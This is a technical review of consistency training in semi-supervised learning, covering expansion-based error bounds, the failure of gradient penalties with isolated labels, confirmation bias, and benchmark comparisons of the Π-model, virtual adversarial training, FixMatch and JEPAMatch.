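With c = 1.5, any set that contains 10% of the class has a neighbourhood that contains at least 15% of the class, and the neighbourhood of that larger set contains at least 22.5%. Expansion fails if a class splits into parts that no augmentation connects. For example, if half of all cat photographs show black cats, half show white cats, and no photograph in one group is a neighbour of any in the other, the neighbourhood of the black-cat group is no larger than the group itself.

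The consistency loss of a classifier G is the probability that some allowed perturbation changes its prediction:

R(G) = P(there is an x′ in B(x) with G(x′) ≠ G(x)).

This is a worst-case measure, closer to virtual adversarial training than to the Π-model, and it counts changes in predicted class rather than differences in probability. When applied to the true classifier G*, it measures how well the perturbations preserve labels. The separation rate μ is an upper bound on R(G*), so at most a fraction μ of inputs have an allowed perturbation that changes their true class.

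### Finding the classes without any labels

Theorem 3.6 of Wei and colleagues uses no labels. It assumes (½, c)-expansion with c > 1, and considers the classifier that minimises R(G) while predicting every class with probability greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2}·R(G). This condition rules out the constant classifier. If the smallest true class has probability above max{2/(c − 1), 2}·μ, then

error, up to a permutation of the classes ≤ max{c/(c − 1), 2}·μ.

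With c = 1.5 and μ = 0.1%, the error is at most 0.3%. The permutation is unavoidable, because without labels nothing determines which group should be called "cat". A few labelled examples can supply the names.

A perfectly consistent classifier must give neighbours the same prediction, because their perturbation sets share a point. If a prediction covered some of a true class but at most half of it, expansion would give those inputs neighbours in the same class with a different prediction, which contradicts consistency. So each prediction covers either none of the class or more than half of it. Only one prediction can cover more than half, so the whole class receives it. Since the classifier must predict every class somewhere, its predictions match the true classes one to one.

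### Correcting wrong pseudo-labels

Theorem 4.3 starts from pseudo-labels, which are predictions that an earlier model made on the unlabelled inputs. Let ā be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The theorem requires ā < 1/3 and expansion by a factor greater than 3 on sets up to size ā. In the bound, c is the smaller of this factor and 1/ā. A new classifier G minimises

(c + 1)/(c − 1) · (disagreement with the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(G),

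and its error satisfies

error(G) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · (pseudo-label error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

If 10% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, the bound takes these values:

| Upper bound on error | μ = 0 | μ = 0.5% | μ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 4 | 6.7% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| c = 6 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| c = 10 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

For c = 4 and μ = 2%, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement on the pseudo-labels. The last row is the best case, since c cannot exceed 1/ā = 10. Stronger augmentation enlarges the neighbourhoods, which raises c, but it also raises μ once it starts to change the true classes of inputs.

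The proof shows that a classifier that repeats too many of the wrong pseudo-labels would disagree with the pseudo-labels more often than the true classifier does. Suppose that c = 6, 10% of pseudo-labels are wrong, and G is perfectly consistent but repeats the mistakes on 4% of all inputs. By expansion, the same-class neighbours of these inputs make up at least 24% of all inputs. At most 10% of inputs have wrong pseudo-labels, so neighbours with correct ones make up at least 14%. Because G is consistent, it gives these neighbours the same wrong answers and so disagrees with their pseudo-labels. It also disagrees on the 6% of inputs where it doesn't repeat the mistake, for a total of at least 20%. The true classifier disagrees on only 10%, so G can't be the minimiser. The same calculation rules out repeating mistakes on more than 10%/(c − 1) = 2% of inputs. G can make new mistakes on at most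 another 2%, which gives the 4% in the table.

Correct pseudo-labels therefore override wrong ones, provided the wrong ones do not form isolated groups. The theorem requires no further information about the true labels, but the pseudo-labels must already be right for more than two-thirds of the examples in every class.

### Why the training set need not expand

The expansion assumption applies to the whole distribution of inputs and would usually be false for a training set. Wei and colleagues prove that a Gaussian class in d dimensions, with variance 1/d in each coordinate, satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion when r = 1/(2√d). For d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, neighbours then lie within 0.018 of each other, while two random samples from the class are typically about 1.41 apart, nearly 80 times as far. A training set of any realistic size would therefore contain no neighbours for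 a graph to connect.

Oberman's bound ran into this problem, because it guarantees nothing if each photograph is connected only to its own copies. Wei and colleagues avoid it by taking the size of the network's weights into account. They bound the network's consistency loss on new inputs by the sum of two terms. The first is the share of training inputs on which the network's margin is below a chosen threshold, where the margin measures how much one can perturb the input and all the hidden layers before the prediction changes. The second grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as 1/√n. If a network of moderate size is robustly consistent on the training inputs, it is therefore probably also consistent on the unseen inputs that link them. Earlier analyses of the cluster assumption used methods without such a limit on size, and needed a number of unlabelled examples exponential in the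 dimension.

Wei and colleagues tested expansion using BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images from random codes, because they needed inputs beyond any finite dataset. They trained a classifier on 1,000 generated images for each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, cars and fruit, and it misclassified 6.26% of new images. For each of 200 further images per class, they searched the generator's codes for a nearby image that the classifier got wrong. They found one within a fixed small distance for 20% of the images, and the pairs looked very similar.

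The misclassified set therefore had a neighbourhood about 3.2 times its size, just above the factor of 3 that the theorem requires. The search may have missed some neighbours, which would make the true factor larger. But the theorem assumes this expansion for every small set, and the test covers only one. Generated images may also be better connected than real photographs, because the generator turns similar codes into similar images.

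Retraining on the classifier's own pseudo-labels for 10,000 new images per class, with a virtual adversarial penalty, reduced the error to 4.31%. The new classifier correctly labelled 67% of the misclassified neighbours from the search, excluding those almost identical to their starting image. None of these neighbours were in its training set. It corrected more of the ones closer to their starting images, as the theory predicts.

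Wei and colleagues also trained networks on one dataset and adapted them to a second without using its labels, for six pairs of datasets. Adding the virtual adversarial penalty to pseudo-labels improved accuracy on every pair, by 0.3 to 19 percentage points. When entropy minimisation replaced the pseudo-labels, accuracy on five of the six pairs was lower than that of a network trained only on the first dataset. Most of these figures come from single runs.

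Later work has adapted these theorems. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a version for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, in which the classifier may label a small share of each input's neighbours differently from the input itself. This is closer to the Π-model, which samples perturbations at random. In the same setting, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) derives expansion from inputs that contain both patterns the weak model can use and patterns only the strong model can use. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends Theorem 4.3 to errors weighted differently by class, and *COSMOS* (2026) applies expansion to models that exchange only pseudo-labels.

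### The limit of small perturbations

The theorems of Wei and colleagues count changes of predicted class over neighbourhoods of a fixed size. The Π-model penalises squared differences, and for small perturbations this becomes a penalty on derivatives. Ghosh and Thiery ask what function such a penalty selects when unlabelled data are unlimited. They describe each input by its coordinates z on a d-dimensional manifold and perturb it by Gaussian noise of size ε in those coordinates. If p(z) is the density of the data, the objective divided appropriately by ε² tends to

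average loss on the labels + λ ∫ ‖∇f(z)‖² p(z) dz.

Among functions that fit the labels exactly, the minimiser f has the smallest integral. Ghosh and Thiery conclude that f is harmonic, meaning that Δf = 0 away from the labelled points, where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f along each coordinate. The value of a harmonic function at a point equals its average over any small sphere centred there, so minimising the integral amounts to label propagation with a continuum of neighbours. The equation Δf = 0 is exact only for evenly spread data. The general condition is ∇·(p∇f) = 0, which lets f change faster where the data density p is low. In one dimension, p·f′ is constant between labels, so f is ten times as steep where the density is a tenth as high.

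They tested this on a unit square full of unlabelled points, with label 1 along one side and 0 along the opposite side. A Π-model with 100 hidden units learned a function that changes linearly between the two sides, which is the harmonic function. The minimiser does not depend on the weight λ as long as the minimiser fits the labels, and in their experiments on artificial data, test performance barely changed as λ varied over two orders of magnitude. They also show that Mean Teacher and the Π-model have the same solution when the learning rate is small, because the averaged and current weights coincide once training has converged.

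### Why the limit fails with isolated labels

In that test the labels filled two whole sides of the square, but real labelled examples are isolated points. Nadler and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, a function can fit any finite set of such points with a gradient penalty close to zero.

Suppose one point has the label 0 and another, at distance 1, has the label 1. Let f equal 1 everywhere except within a distance ε of the first point, where it falls linearly to 0. The slope there is 1/ε, so the squared gradient is 1/ε². But the ball in which f varies has a volume proportional to εᵈ, which makes the total cost proportional to

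εᵈ⁻².

In ten dimensions, reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 divides the penalty by 100 million. In two dimensions, this function's penalty doesn't shrink, but a logarithmic version has a penalty proportional to 1/log(1/ε), which tends slowly to zero. Minimising the penalty therefore leads towards a nearly constant function with ever narrower spikes at the labelled points. This is why the harmonic problem that Ghosh and Thiery state for a finite set of labelled points has no minimiser in two or more dimensions.

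The random walk gives another explanation. As unlabelled points accumulate, a walk takes longer to hit one of the few labelled points, and by then its position no longer depends on where it started. A walk from any starting point therefore has the same chance of reaching a point labelled +1 first.

Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, one per class, and labelled two points in each. The exact solution was almost flat, and classifying by its sign gave a 45% error. Stopping label propagation after 1,000 steps, before it had converged, gave 17%. A well-chosen threshold still separated the classes, so the tiny differences in the function's values retained some information. In a 20-dimensional version, the error at the ideal threshold even fell slightly as unlabelled points were added. However, four labels provide little basis for choosing that threshold.

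*Analysis and algorithms for ℓ_p-based semi-supervised learning on graphs* (2019) also shows the spikes, using two labelled and 100,000 unlabelled points on a square. According to *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (2020), the labels lose their influence in the limit if the labelled share of the data is much smaller than the square of the distance over which points are linked. *Properly-weighted graph Laplacian for semi-supervised learning* (2018) reports that penalising a higher power of the gradient solves the problem exactly when the power exceeds the dimension. The paper proposes a different remedy, which gives more weight to links near labelled points.

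### What the network and the augmentations must add

The Π-model works with a few labels per class, so something outside this limit must prevent the spikes. Larger perturbations alone are not enough. Nadler and colleagues show that with neighbourhoods of fixed size and unlimited data, a function that is zero everywhere except at the labelled points has zero loss, even in one dimension.

The Π-model also applies its classification loss to perturbed copies of the labelled images, so each label covers a region instead of a point. If the augmentations are varied enough that the regions around different photographs overlap, many unlabelled inputs lie near the edge of a labelled region, where the consistency loss penalises a change of prediction. The expansion condition makes this precise by requiring the border of any small set to contain a substantial share of the data. Tiny perturbations in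 a high-dimensional space do not satisfy it unless the network generalises consistency from one image to others.

The network must therefore make narrow spikes difficult to learn. A limit on its steepness helps only if it forces any spike to be about as wide as a cluster. The network must also learn enough from a handful of labels for its initial predictions to be right for most of each class, because the correction theorem assumes this. Architecture and training together produce these tendencies, which theory only partly explains. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li and Pan, 2024) analyses convolutional networks trained with FixMatch, which uses confident predictions on lightly altered images as pseudo-labels for heavily altered copies. In the paper's model, each class has several distinguishing features, and supervised training learns a random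 subset of them while FixMatch learns them all. For example, a network that recognises cats only by their ears can use its pseudo-labels to learn about whiskers.

### When unlabelled data cannot help

All these results assume that the distribution of inputs is related to their labels. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál studied semi-supervised learning without that assumption. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, which is more than any number of unlabelled examples could provide. For simple classifiers on a line, such as a single threshold, and smooth input distributions, this knowledge reduced the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that the same holds for all classifiers and distributions.

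They also show that a boundary in a sparse region can be wrong even if each class forms one clean cluster. Let one class follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same spread. The best boundary is at 1, which is the densest point of the combined data. If the second Gaussian instead has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the data do have a sparse point between the classes, but a boundary there has an error of about 10.8%, compared with 8.5% at the best boundary. (Their figures of 0.21 and 0.17 are sums of the two classes' error rates, which is twice the error when the classes are equally common.)

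One analysis finds that, under a strict form of the cluster assumption, knowing the input distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about d, the dimension of the inputs. The paper presents this as a limitation, but d is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the bound allows every reduction reported for such images.

Balcan and Blum's framework makes the required assumption explicit. The user chooses a measure of compatibility between a classifier and the unlabelled data, and the learner considers only classifiers that score well. For consistency training, the natural measure is 1 − R(G). With fewer candidates, the learner needs fewer labels, as in the example of the 20 groups. Ben-David and colleagues object that the framework does not verify the assumption. If it is false, the learner may have discarded every good classifier, and adding labels cannot restore them.

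Later results weakened the conclusion that unlabelled data barely help. In *Unlabeled data*, Singh, Nowak and Zhu describe large classes of problems in which unlabelled data bring substantial gains. In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi construct a family of input distributions for which a learner that knows the distribution quickly reaches low error. Any purely supervised learner, whatever its sample size, does hardly better than guessing on some member of the family.

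Dughmi and Pour (*Relatively Smart*, 2026) trace such large gains to guarantees that nobody could check. Suppose that all but 1,000 of a million points share a label. If all points are equally likely, predicting the first label seen has an expected error of roughly 0.2%. But the error would be much higher if the 1,000 exceptions were much more likely to be drawn than the other points, and ruling this out takes on the order of 1,000 unlabelled samples. For two-class problems that some available classifier solves perfectly, they prove that a supervised learner with on the order of m² labels can match, up to a constant factor, any error rate certifiable from m samples. They also prove that this squaring is nearly unavoidable for supervised learners. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) examines whether unlabelled data could remove the need for the extra labels, and whether a practical algorithm could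 do it.

The direction of causation may decide whether the input distribution carries information about the labels. *Don't Fear the Unlabelled* (Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei, 2022) cites a 2012 analysis by Schölkopf and colleagues, who identified causal settings in which semi-supervised learning may fail systematically. If the input causes the label, as a gene sequence causes a protein's shape, how often different inputs occur may reveal nothing about how inputs determine labels. If the label causes the input, as the intention to write a 7 causes the shape on the page, the inputs are a mixture of what each label produces, and clusters can reveal the labels. Digits and photographs of objects mostly belong to the second kind, which may be one reason consistency methods do well on them.

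Schmutz and colleagues consider the smoothness and cluster assumptions essentially untestable. They propose subtracting the average penalty on the labelled inputs from the average penalty on the unlabelled ones. If the labelled inputs were chosen at random, the two averages have the same expected value, so the objective is an unbiased estimate of the true error for any penalty. On average, the correction also stops the penalty from favouring consistent models, so the main benefit left is that it may reduce the random variation in the estimate.

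### Consistently wrong

Even if every perturbation preserves the true label, training can make a model's predictions consistent but wrong. Tarvainen and Valpola warned about this confirmation bias. Suppose 60% of the images in a well-connected cluster of cats have the pseudo-label "dog". A classifier that labels every image "dog" differs from 40% of the pseudo-labels, while one that labels every image "cat" differs from 60%. Both are perfectly consistent, but the first fits the pseudo-labels better, so training spreads "dog" through the cluster's connections and raises the error from 60% to 100%. Here μ is zero and expansion may be excellent, but the share of wrong pseudo-labels exceeds the one-third limit in Theorem 4.3.

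The usual defence is to train only on confident pseudo-labels. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes how FixMatch uses a fixed confidence threshold, while its successors FlexMatch and FreeMatch adjust theirs by class or during training. Filtering by confidence works if the model's wrong predictions have low confidence. But Amini and colleagues caution that a very high threshold relies too heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased, because the model learned it from a small labelled sample.

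*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors that must adapt to new kinds of images, concludes that averaged targets, as in Mean Teacher, slow the drift towards the model's own errors but leave the feedback loop in place. The average can settle near the correct label only if the model's predictions are already centred on it.

The same failure occurs in language models that train on agreement among their own answers. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Rewarding a wrong majority answer makes the model give it more often, which strengthens the majority in the next round. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) attributes the eventual collapse of such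 training to rewarding consistency over correctness. Training was much more stable, with comparable performance, when the majority answers came from a fixed earlier model. Theorem 4.3 also assumes fixed pseudo-labels, but the targets in the Π-model and virtual adversarial training change with the model, so an early mistake can become a target for the rest of training.

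## How far did test error fall, and did the gains survive fair comparison?

When labels were scarce, the first consistency methods cut test error by 12% to 86%. The table shows their main results from 2016 and 2017, with the supervised baseline where the original paper reported one.

| Method | Dataset and labels | Error with labels alone (%) | Error with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation/stability loss | MNIST, 100 | 5.44 | 0.76 |
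| The same plus mutual exclusivity | SVHN, 1% | 12.25 | 6.03 |
| | NORB, 1% | 10.01 | 2.15 |
| | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13.60 | 11.29 |
| | ImageNet, 10% (top-5) | 45.91 | 39.84 |
| Π-model | SVHN, 1,000 | 19.30 | 4.82 |
| | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 34.85 | 12.36 |
| | CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 44.56 | 39.19 |
| | CIFAR-10, all 50,000 | 6.05 | 5.56 |
| Virtual adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | not reported | 11.36 |
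| The same plus entropy minimisation | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | not reported | 10.55 |
| Virtual adversarial training | CIFAR-10, all 50,000 | 6.67 | 5.81 |

Sajjadi and colleagues reported the results for the transformation/stability loss, Laine and Aila those for the Π-model, and Miyato and colleagues those for virtual adversarial training. Top-5 error is the share of test examples whose true class is not among the network's five most probable classes.

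The MNIST error of 0.76% is an average over five random choices of the 100 labelled digits. Its standard deviation is 0.61 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on which digits were chosen. Adding the mutual-exclusivity loss lowered the average error to 0.55% and the standard deviation to 0.16. The same network trained on all 60,000 labels without either loss had an error of 0.32%.

The improvement on ImageNet was more modest. With ten per cent of the labels, or about 128,000 labelled photographs, the two losses together lowered the error by 6 points. A network of the same type trained with every label reaches an error of 18.2%, nearly 28 points below the baseline. The mutual-exclusivity loss alone had earlier lowered the error by 2.7 points, so not all of the gain comes from consistency.

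When every label was available, the penalty did little. The error on NORB was 1.63% with or without it, and the Π-model lowered the error on CIFAR-100 only from 26.42% to 26.32%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were 0.5 points for the Π-model and 0.9 for virtual adversarial training. Laine and Aila suggest that the penalty makes a network more resistant to ambiguous labels. They tested a more extreme case by replacing some of the SVHN labels with random ones. Even a small share of random labels hurt ordinary training. Temporal ensembling was almost unaffected when half the labels were random, and still classified over 90% of images correctly when 80% were. For the higher shares, Laine and Aila raised the penalty's maximum weight to a hundred times its usual value.

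### Two baselines for the same 4,000 labels

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the penalty lowered the error by 22.5 points in Laine and Aila's experiments but by only 2.3 points in those of Sajjadi and his co-authors. The final errors are just over one point apart, so almost all of the difference between the two reductions comes from the supervised baselines, which were 34.85% and 13.60% respectively.

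Laine and Aila attribute this to augmentation. They only shifted and mirrored the images, whereas Sajjadi and colleagues also rotated, stretched and sheared them, and used random pooling. Laine and Aila point out that the resulting baseline already beat every earlier semi-supervised result. Strongly perturbing the labelled images alone may therefore have achieved much of what the Π-model needed 46,000 unlabelled images to achieve.

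Augmentation is probably not the whole explanation. Tarvainen and Valpola reported a supervised baseline of 20.66% for ostensibly the same network as Laine and Aila's. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) use this discrepancy to argue that researchers had not always got the best performance out of the supervised model. Tarvainen and Valpola's version removes about 14 of the 21 points between the two original baselines, so the details of training may matter as much as the choice of augmentation.

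### One network and equal tuning

Oliver and colleagues therefore compared the methods on the same network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, and gave each method the same tuning budget. An automatic search tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each method and 1,000 for the supervised baseline. They then replaced the best settings with a simpler set that worked about as well and was the same for every method except for the learning rate, the weight of the penalty and settings specific to one method, such as ε in virtual adversarial training.

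| Test error (%) | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Π-model | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| The same plus entropy minimisation | 13.13 | 5.35 |

The gains survived in Oliver and colleagues' comparison, but they were smaller. The Π-model's improvement on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.5 points to 3.9. The better baseline accounts for 14.6 points of the drop, and the other 4 arose because the Π-model had a higher error than in the original paper. Oliver and colleagues caution that their error rates are not directly comparable with those in the original papers, because their network and training procedure differ from earlier ones.

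On CIFAR-10, the Π-model removed 19% of the baseline's errors and virtual adversarial training removed 32%. The Π-model's reduction is close to the 17% that Sajjadi and colleagues had obtained over their strong baseline, and far below Laine and Aila's 65%. On SVHN, the reductions were 44% for the Π-model and 56% for virtual adversarial training. All these differences are several times larger than the standard deviations, which are at most 0.63 points.

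Oliver and colleagues also tried to match these results without unlabelled data. They trained Shake-Shake, a large network with strong built-in regularisation, on labelled images augmented by mirroring, random cropping and blanking out a square patch. With 4,000 labels, its error was 13.4%, lower than that of virtual adversarial training on the smaller network. They acknowledge that comparing different networks is unfair, and they did not report results for Shake-Shake with a consistency penalty, which might have lowered its error further. But their result means that a low error rate is weak evidence for a method unless the baseline uses the same network.

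Transfer learning gave a lower error than every semi-supervised method on the same network. Oliver and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet on ImageNet, with the images reduced to 32 pixels square, and then on the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The error was 12.09%, although they had not tuned the procedure. Many ImageNet classes resemble those of CIFAR-10, and removing the 252 most similar classes raised the error to 12.91%, about the same as the best semi-supervised result. Transfer from ImageNet to SVHN gave no convincing results, so this approach needs a related dataset that is already labelled.

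The methods' errors converged as the number of labels grew. With fewer labels on SVHN, virtual adversarial training still performed well, while the Π-model got steadily worse. Oliver and colleagues also added unlabelled digits from an extra set of 531,131 SVHN images. Performance levelled off at about 80,000 unlabelled images, and the Π-model and pseudo-labelling seemed to get slightly worse with more.

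### Choosing settings with few labels

Even this comparison gave the methods an advantage they would not have in practice. Researchers choose settings such as the penalty's weight by measuring error on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training. The standard validation set for SVHN has about 7,000 images, seven times as many as the 1,000 labelled images used for training, and anyone who had all 8,000 labels in practice would train on most of them.

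Oliver and colleagues calculate how many validation images a reliable choice requires. If a model's true error is e and its measured error on n independent images is ê, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|ê − e| < p) > 1 − 2 exp(−2np²).

We need about 18,400 images to be 95% sure that the measured error is within one percentage point of the true error. With 100 images, a tenth of the SVHN training set, we can be 95% sure only that it is within 13.6 points.

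The inequality covers the worst case and is pessimistic for low error rates. If the true error is 6%, the measured error on 100 images has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is still more than the 1.6-point gap between the Π-model and virtual adversarial training on SVHN. Oliver and colleagues confirmed the problem by evaluating their trained models on ten separate validation sets of each size. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 images but not with 100. Comparing the models on the same validation images removed some of the shared variation but did not solve the problem.

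### Unlabelled images of other classes

In the standard tests, every unlabelled image belongs to one of the labelled classes, because researchers create the unlabelled set by hiding labels in a labelled dataset. Unlabelled data gathered for a real task may include other classes. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a classifier for ten people's faces, trained partly on unlabelled photographs of strangers.

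They tested such a mismatch on CIFAR-10 by training networks to recognise its six kinds of animals, with 400 labelled images of each. They drew the unlabelled images from four classes and varied how many of these were animals. When none were, the unlabelled images showed only airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. The mismatch raised every method's error, and could raise it above that of a network trained on the labelled images alone.

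Laine and Aila had found the opposite. They trained on CIFAR-100 with all 50,000 labels and added 500,000 random photographs from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures from the internet. Most of the added photographs belonged to none of the hundred classes, but the error of temporal ensembling still fell from 26.30% to 23.62%, and that of the Π-model from 26.32% to 25.79%. Adding 237,203 images from the hundred classes instead gave 23.79% for temporal ensembling and 25.43% for the Π-model. Matching the classes therefore made little difference, even though the matched set contained about a third of the CIFAR-100 images, including test images, without their labels. Laine and Aila concluded that the extra data only need to be roughly the same kind of input, in this case natural images.

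Several differences between the two experiments could reconcile their results. Laine and Aila had 50,000 labels, while Oliver and colleagues had 2,400. With 500 labels per class, the labelled images largely determine the boundaries between classes, so the extra images can do little harm. The network relies more on the unlabelled images when it has fewer labels, and photographs of trucks contain little information about the boundary between cats and dogs.

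The experiments also differed in their unlabelled data. Laine and Aila added images to a training set that already covered every class and applied the penalty to all the images. In the other experiment, mismatched images replaced matched ones, so the network lost useful unlabelled data as the mismatch grew. That loss could explain why the error rose with the mismatch, but not why it rose above the supervised baseline.

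Tuning could explain that. A penalty with zero weight has no effect, so a method with a well-chosen weight should do about as well as the baseline or better. Oliver and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for matched data and note that retuning might narrow the gap. Laine and Aila, by contrast, tripled the maximum weight for the Π-model and raised it tenfold for temporal ensembling when they added Tiny Images. However, a user with few labels may not be able to find the right weight, because a small validation set gives such noisy measurements. Neither paper varied the number of labels and the tuning separately, so their relative importance remains open.

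### Stronger augmentation: UDA and FixMatch

The next methods kept the consistency penalty but made the perturbations much stronger. Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2019, replaces simple noise with augmentations developed for supervised training. For images, these are random sequences of operations such as shearing and colour changes. For text, one augmentation is to translate a sentence into another language and back.

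FixMatch followed in 2020. For each unlabelled image xᵢ it takes these steps:

1. Make a weakly augmented copy, for example by mirroring or shifting the image, and compute the class probabilities pᵢʷ.
2. Take the most probable class, ŷᵢ, as a pseudo-label. If its probability exceeds a threshold τ, set Mᵢ = 1. Otherwise set Mᵢ = 0, which leaves the image out of this training step.
3. Make a strongly augmented copy, for example by distorting its colours, and compute the probabilities pᵢˢ.
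4. Average the loss −Mᵢ log pᵢˢ[ŷᵢ] over the unlabelled images, and add it to the ordinary loss on the labelled ones.

Suppose FixMatch's confidence threshold τ is 0.95, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 for the weak copy and 0.40 for the strong one. FixMatch takes "cat" as the target for the strong copy, so the loss is −log 0.40 ≈ 0.92, and training pushes that copy's probability of "cat" towards 1. If the probability for the weak copy were 0.90, the image would add nothing to the loss. The Π-model would instead treat the two copies alike and pull their predictions towards each other.

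*JEPAMatch* (Aghababaei-Harandi, Sportisse and Amini, 2026) lists error rates for these methods on CIFAR-100 and on STL-10, a ten-class dataset with few labels. STL-10's unlabelled images include some animals and vehicles from outside the ten classes.

| Test error (%) | CIFAR-100, 400 labels | CIFAR-100, 2,500 | CIFAR-100, 10,000 | STL-10, 40 | STL-10, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 87.45 | 57.74 | 36.55 | 74.68 | 32.64 |
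| Mean Teacher | 81.11 | 45.17 | 31.75 | 71.72 | 33.90 |
| UDA | 46.39 | 27.73 | 22.49 | 37.42 | 6.64 |
| FixMatch | 46.42 | 28.03 | 22.20 | 35.97 | 6.25 |
| FlexMatch | 39.94 | 26.49 | 21.90 | 29.15 | 5.77 |
| JEPAMatch | 34.25 | 22.59 | 18.55 | 13.44 | 4.28 |

With four labels per class on CIFAR-100, Mean Teacher misclassified 81% of the test images and FixMatch 46%. The relative difference was even larger on STL-10 with 1,000 labels, where Mean Teacher's error was 33.90% and FixMatch's was 6.25%. FixMatch changed the targets as well as the augmentation, so these figures do not isolate the effect of augmentation. But pseudo-labels alone did worse than Mean Teacher on four of the five tests, and UDA and FixMatch, which use strong augmentation with different targets, had nearly the same errors. These results suggest that most of the improvement came from augmentation. The comparison has no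 supervised baseline, so it does not show how much strong augmentation would have achieved with the labelled images alone.

### JEPAMatch

FixMatch typically needs about a million training steps. At first its predictions are too uncertain to pass the threshold, so it discards most unlabelled images. Its fixed threshold also favours easy classes, because their predictions pass it more often. FlexMatch addresses this problem with class-specific thresholds.

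Aghababaei-Harandi and colleagues built JEPAMatch on FlexMatch and added a consistency penalty on features, the network's internal description of an image before it assigns a class. The features of the strong copy and of six small crops must resemble those of the weak copy. The penalty applies to every unlabelled image from the start, whether or not the network's prediction is confident.

The network could satisfy the new penalty by giving every image the same features, the constant solution again. JEPAMatch therefore adds a second term, SIGReg, which spreads the features out so that they follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. After a warm-up phase, SIGReg instead forms a separate Gaussian cluster for each class, with a target standard deviation that shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1, and a further term pushes the clusters apart. In a test with 10,000 labels on a smaller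 network, accuracy was 73.18% at the best setting and 70.19% without SIGReg. Without SIGReg, the feature penalty gave almost no improvement over runs in which its weight was a tenth as large.

JEPAMatch needed about 131,000 steps, an eighth of the usual number, although each step took longer because of the extra crops. Adding its feature terms to FlexMatch and two similar methods lowered the error of all three by 4.4 to 4.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. Its lead over the best competing methods is much less certain. RegMixMatch's error with 400 labels was 35.27%, one point higher than JEPAMatch's, but JEPAMatch's standard deviation over three runs was two points. Another method had the lowest error in two of the five tests in the table.

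The reason for spreading features out in this way comes from LeJEPA, an earlier method for learning image features without labels. Das and Chaudhari (2026) dispute this reasoning in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*. They find that SIGReg does not make the features Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. They also argue that it should not, because such a distribution conflicts with the requirement that different views of an image have similar features. Their replacement imposes weaker conditions and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer epochs. Their work undermines the theoretical case for JEPAMatch's feature target but does not change its measured error rates.

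### Against pretrained models

All the results so far, apart from the transfer experiments, come from networks that started with random weights. Today most image classifiers start from a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on millions of images or more. *Erasing the Bias* (2024) found that fine-tuning such a model gave much better semi-supervised results than training a Wide ResNet from scratch.

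Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, asked whether semi-supervised methods still help when training starts from a foundation model. The old benchmarks are now too easy to answer this. A linear classifier trained on features from a frozen foundation model, DINOv2, reached 11.9% error on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels (100 per class). JEPAMatch's error was 18.55% with the same number of labels and 40,000 unlabelled images, although DINOv2 had already been trained on far more images.

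They therefore chose six harder datasets, which cover textures, scenes, satellite images, eye disease, counting objects and estimating distances in driving scenes. They tested each dataset with two different numbers of labels, making 12 tests. Their two foundation models were CLIP and DINOv2. To avoid tuning on labels that a user would not have, they selected settings using seven criteria that need only unlabelled validation images. The table shows the average accuracy over the 12 tests. LoRA and AdaptFormer fine-tune a small number of parameters and leave most of the model unchanged.

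| Average accuracy (%) | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| FineSSL | 53.9 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 46.8 |
| Ensemble self-training | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

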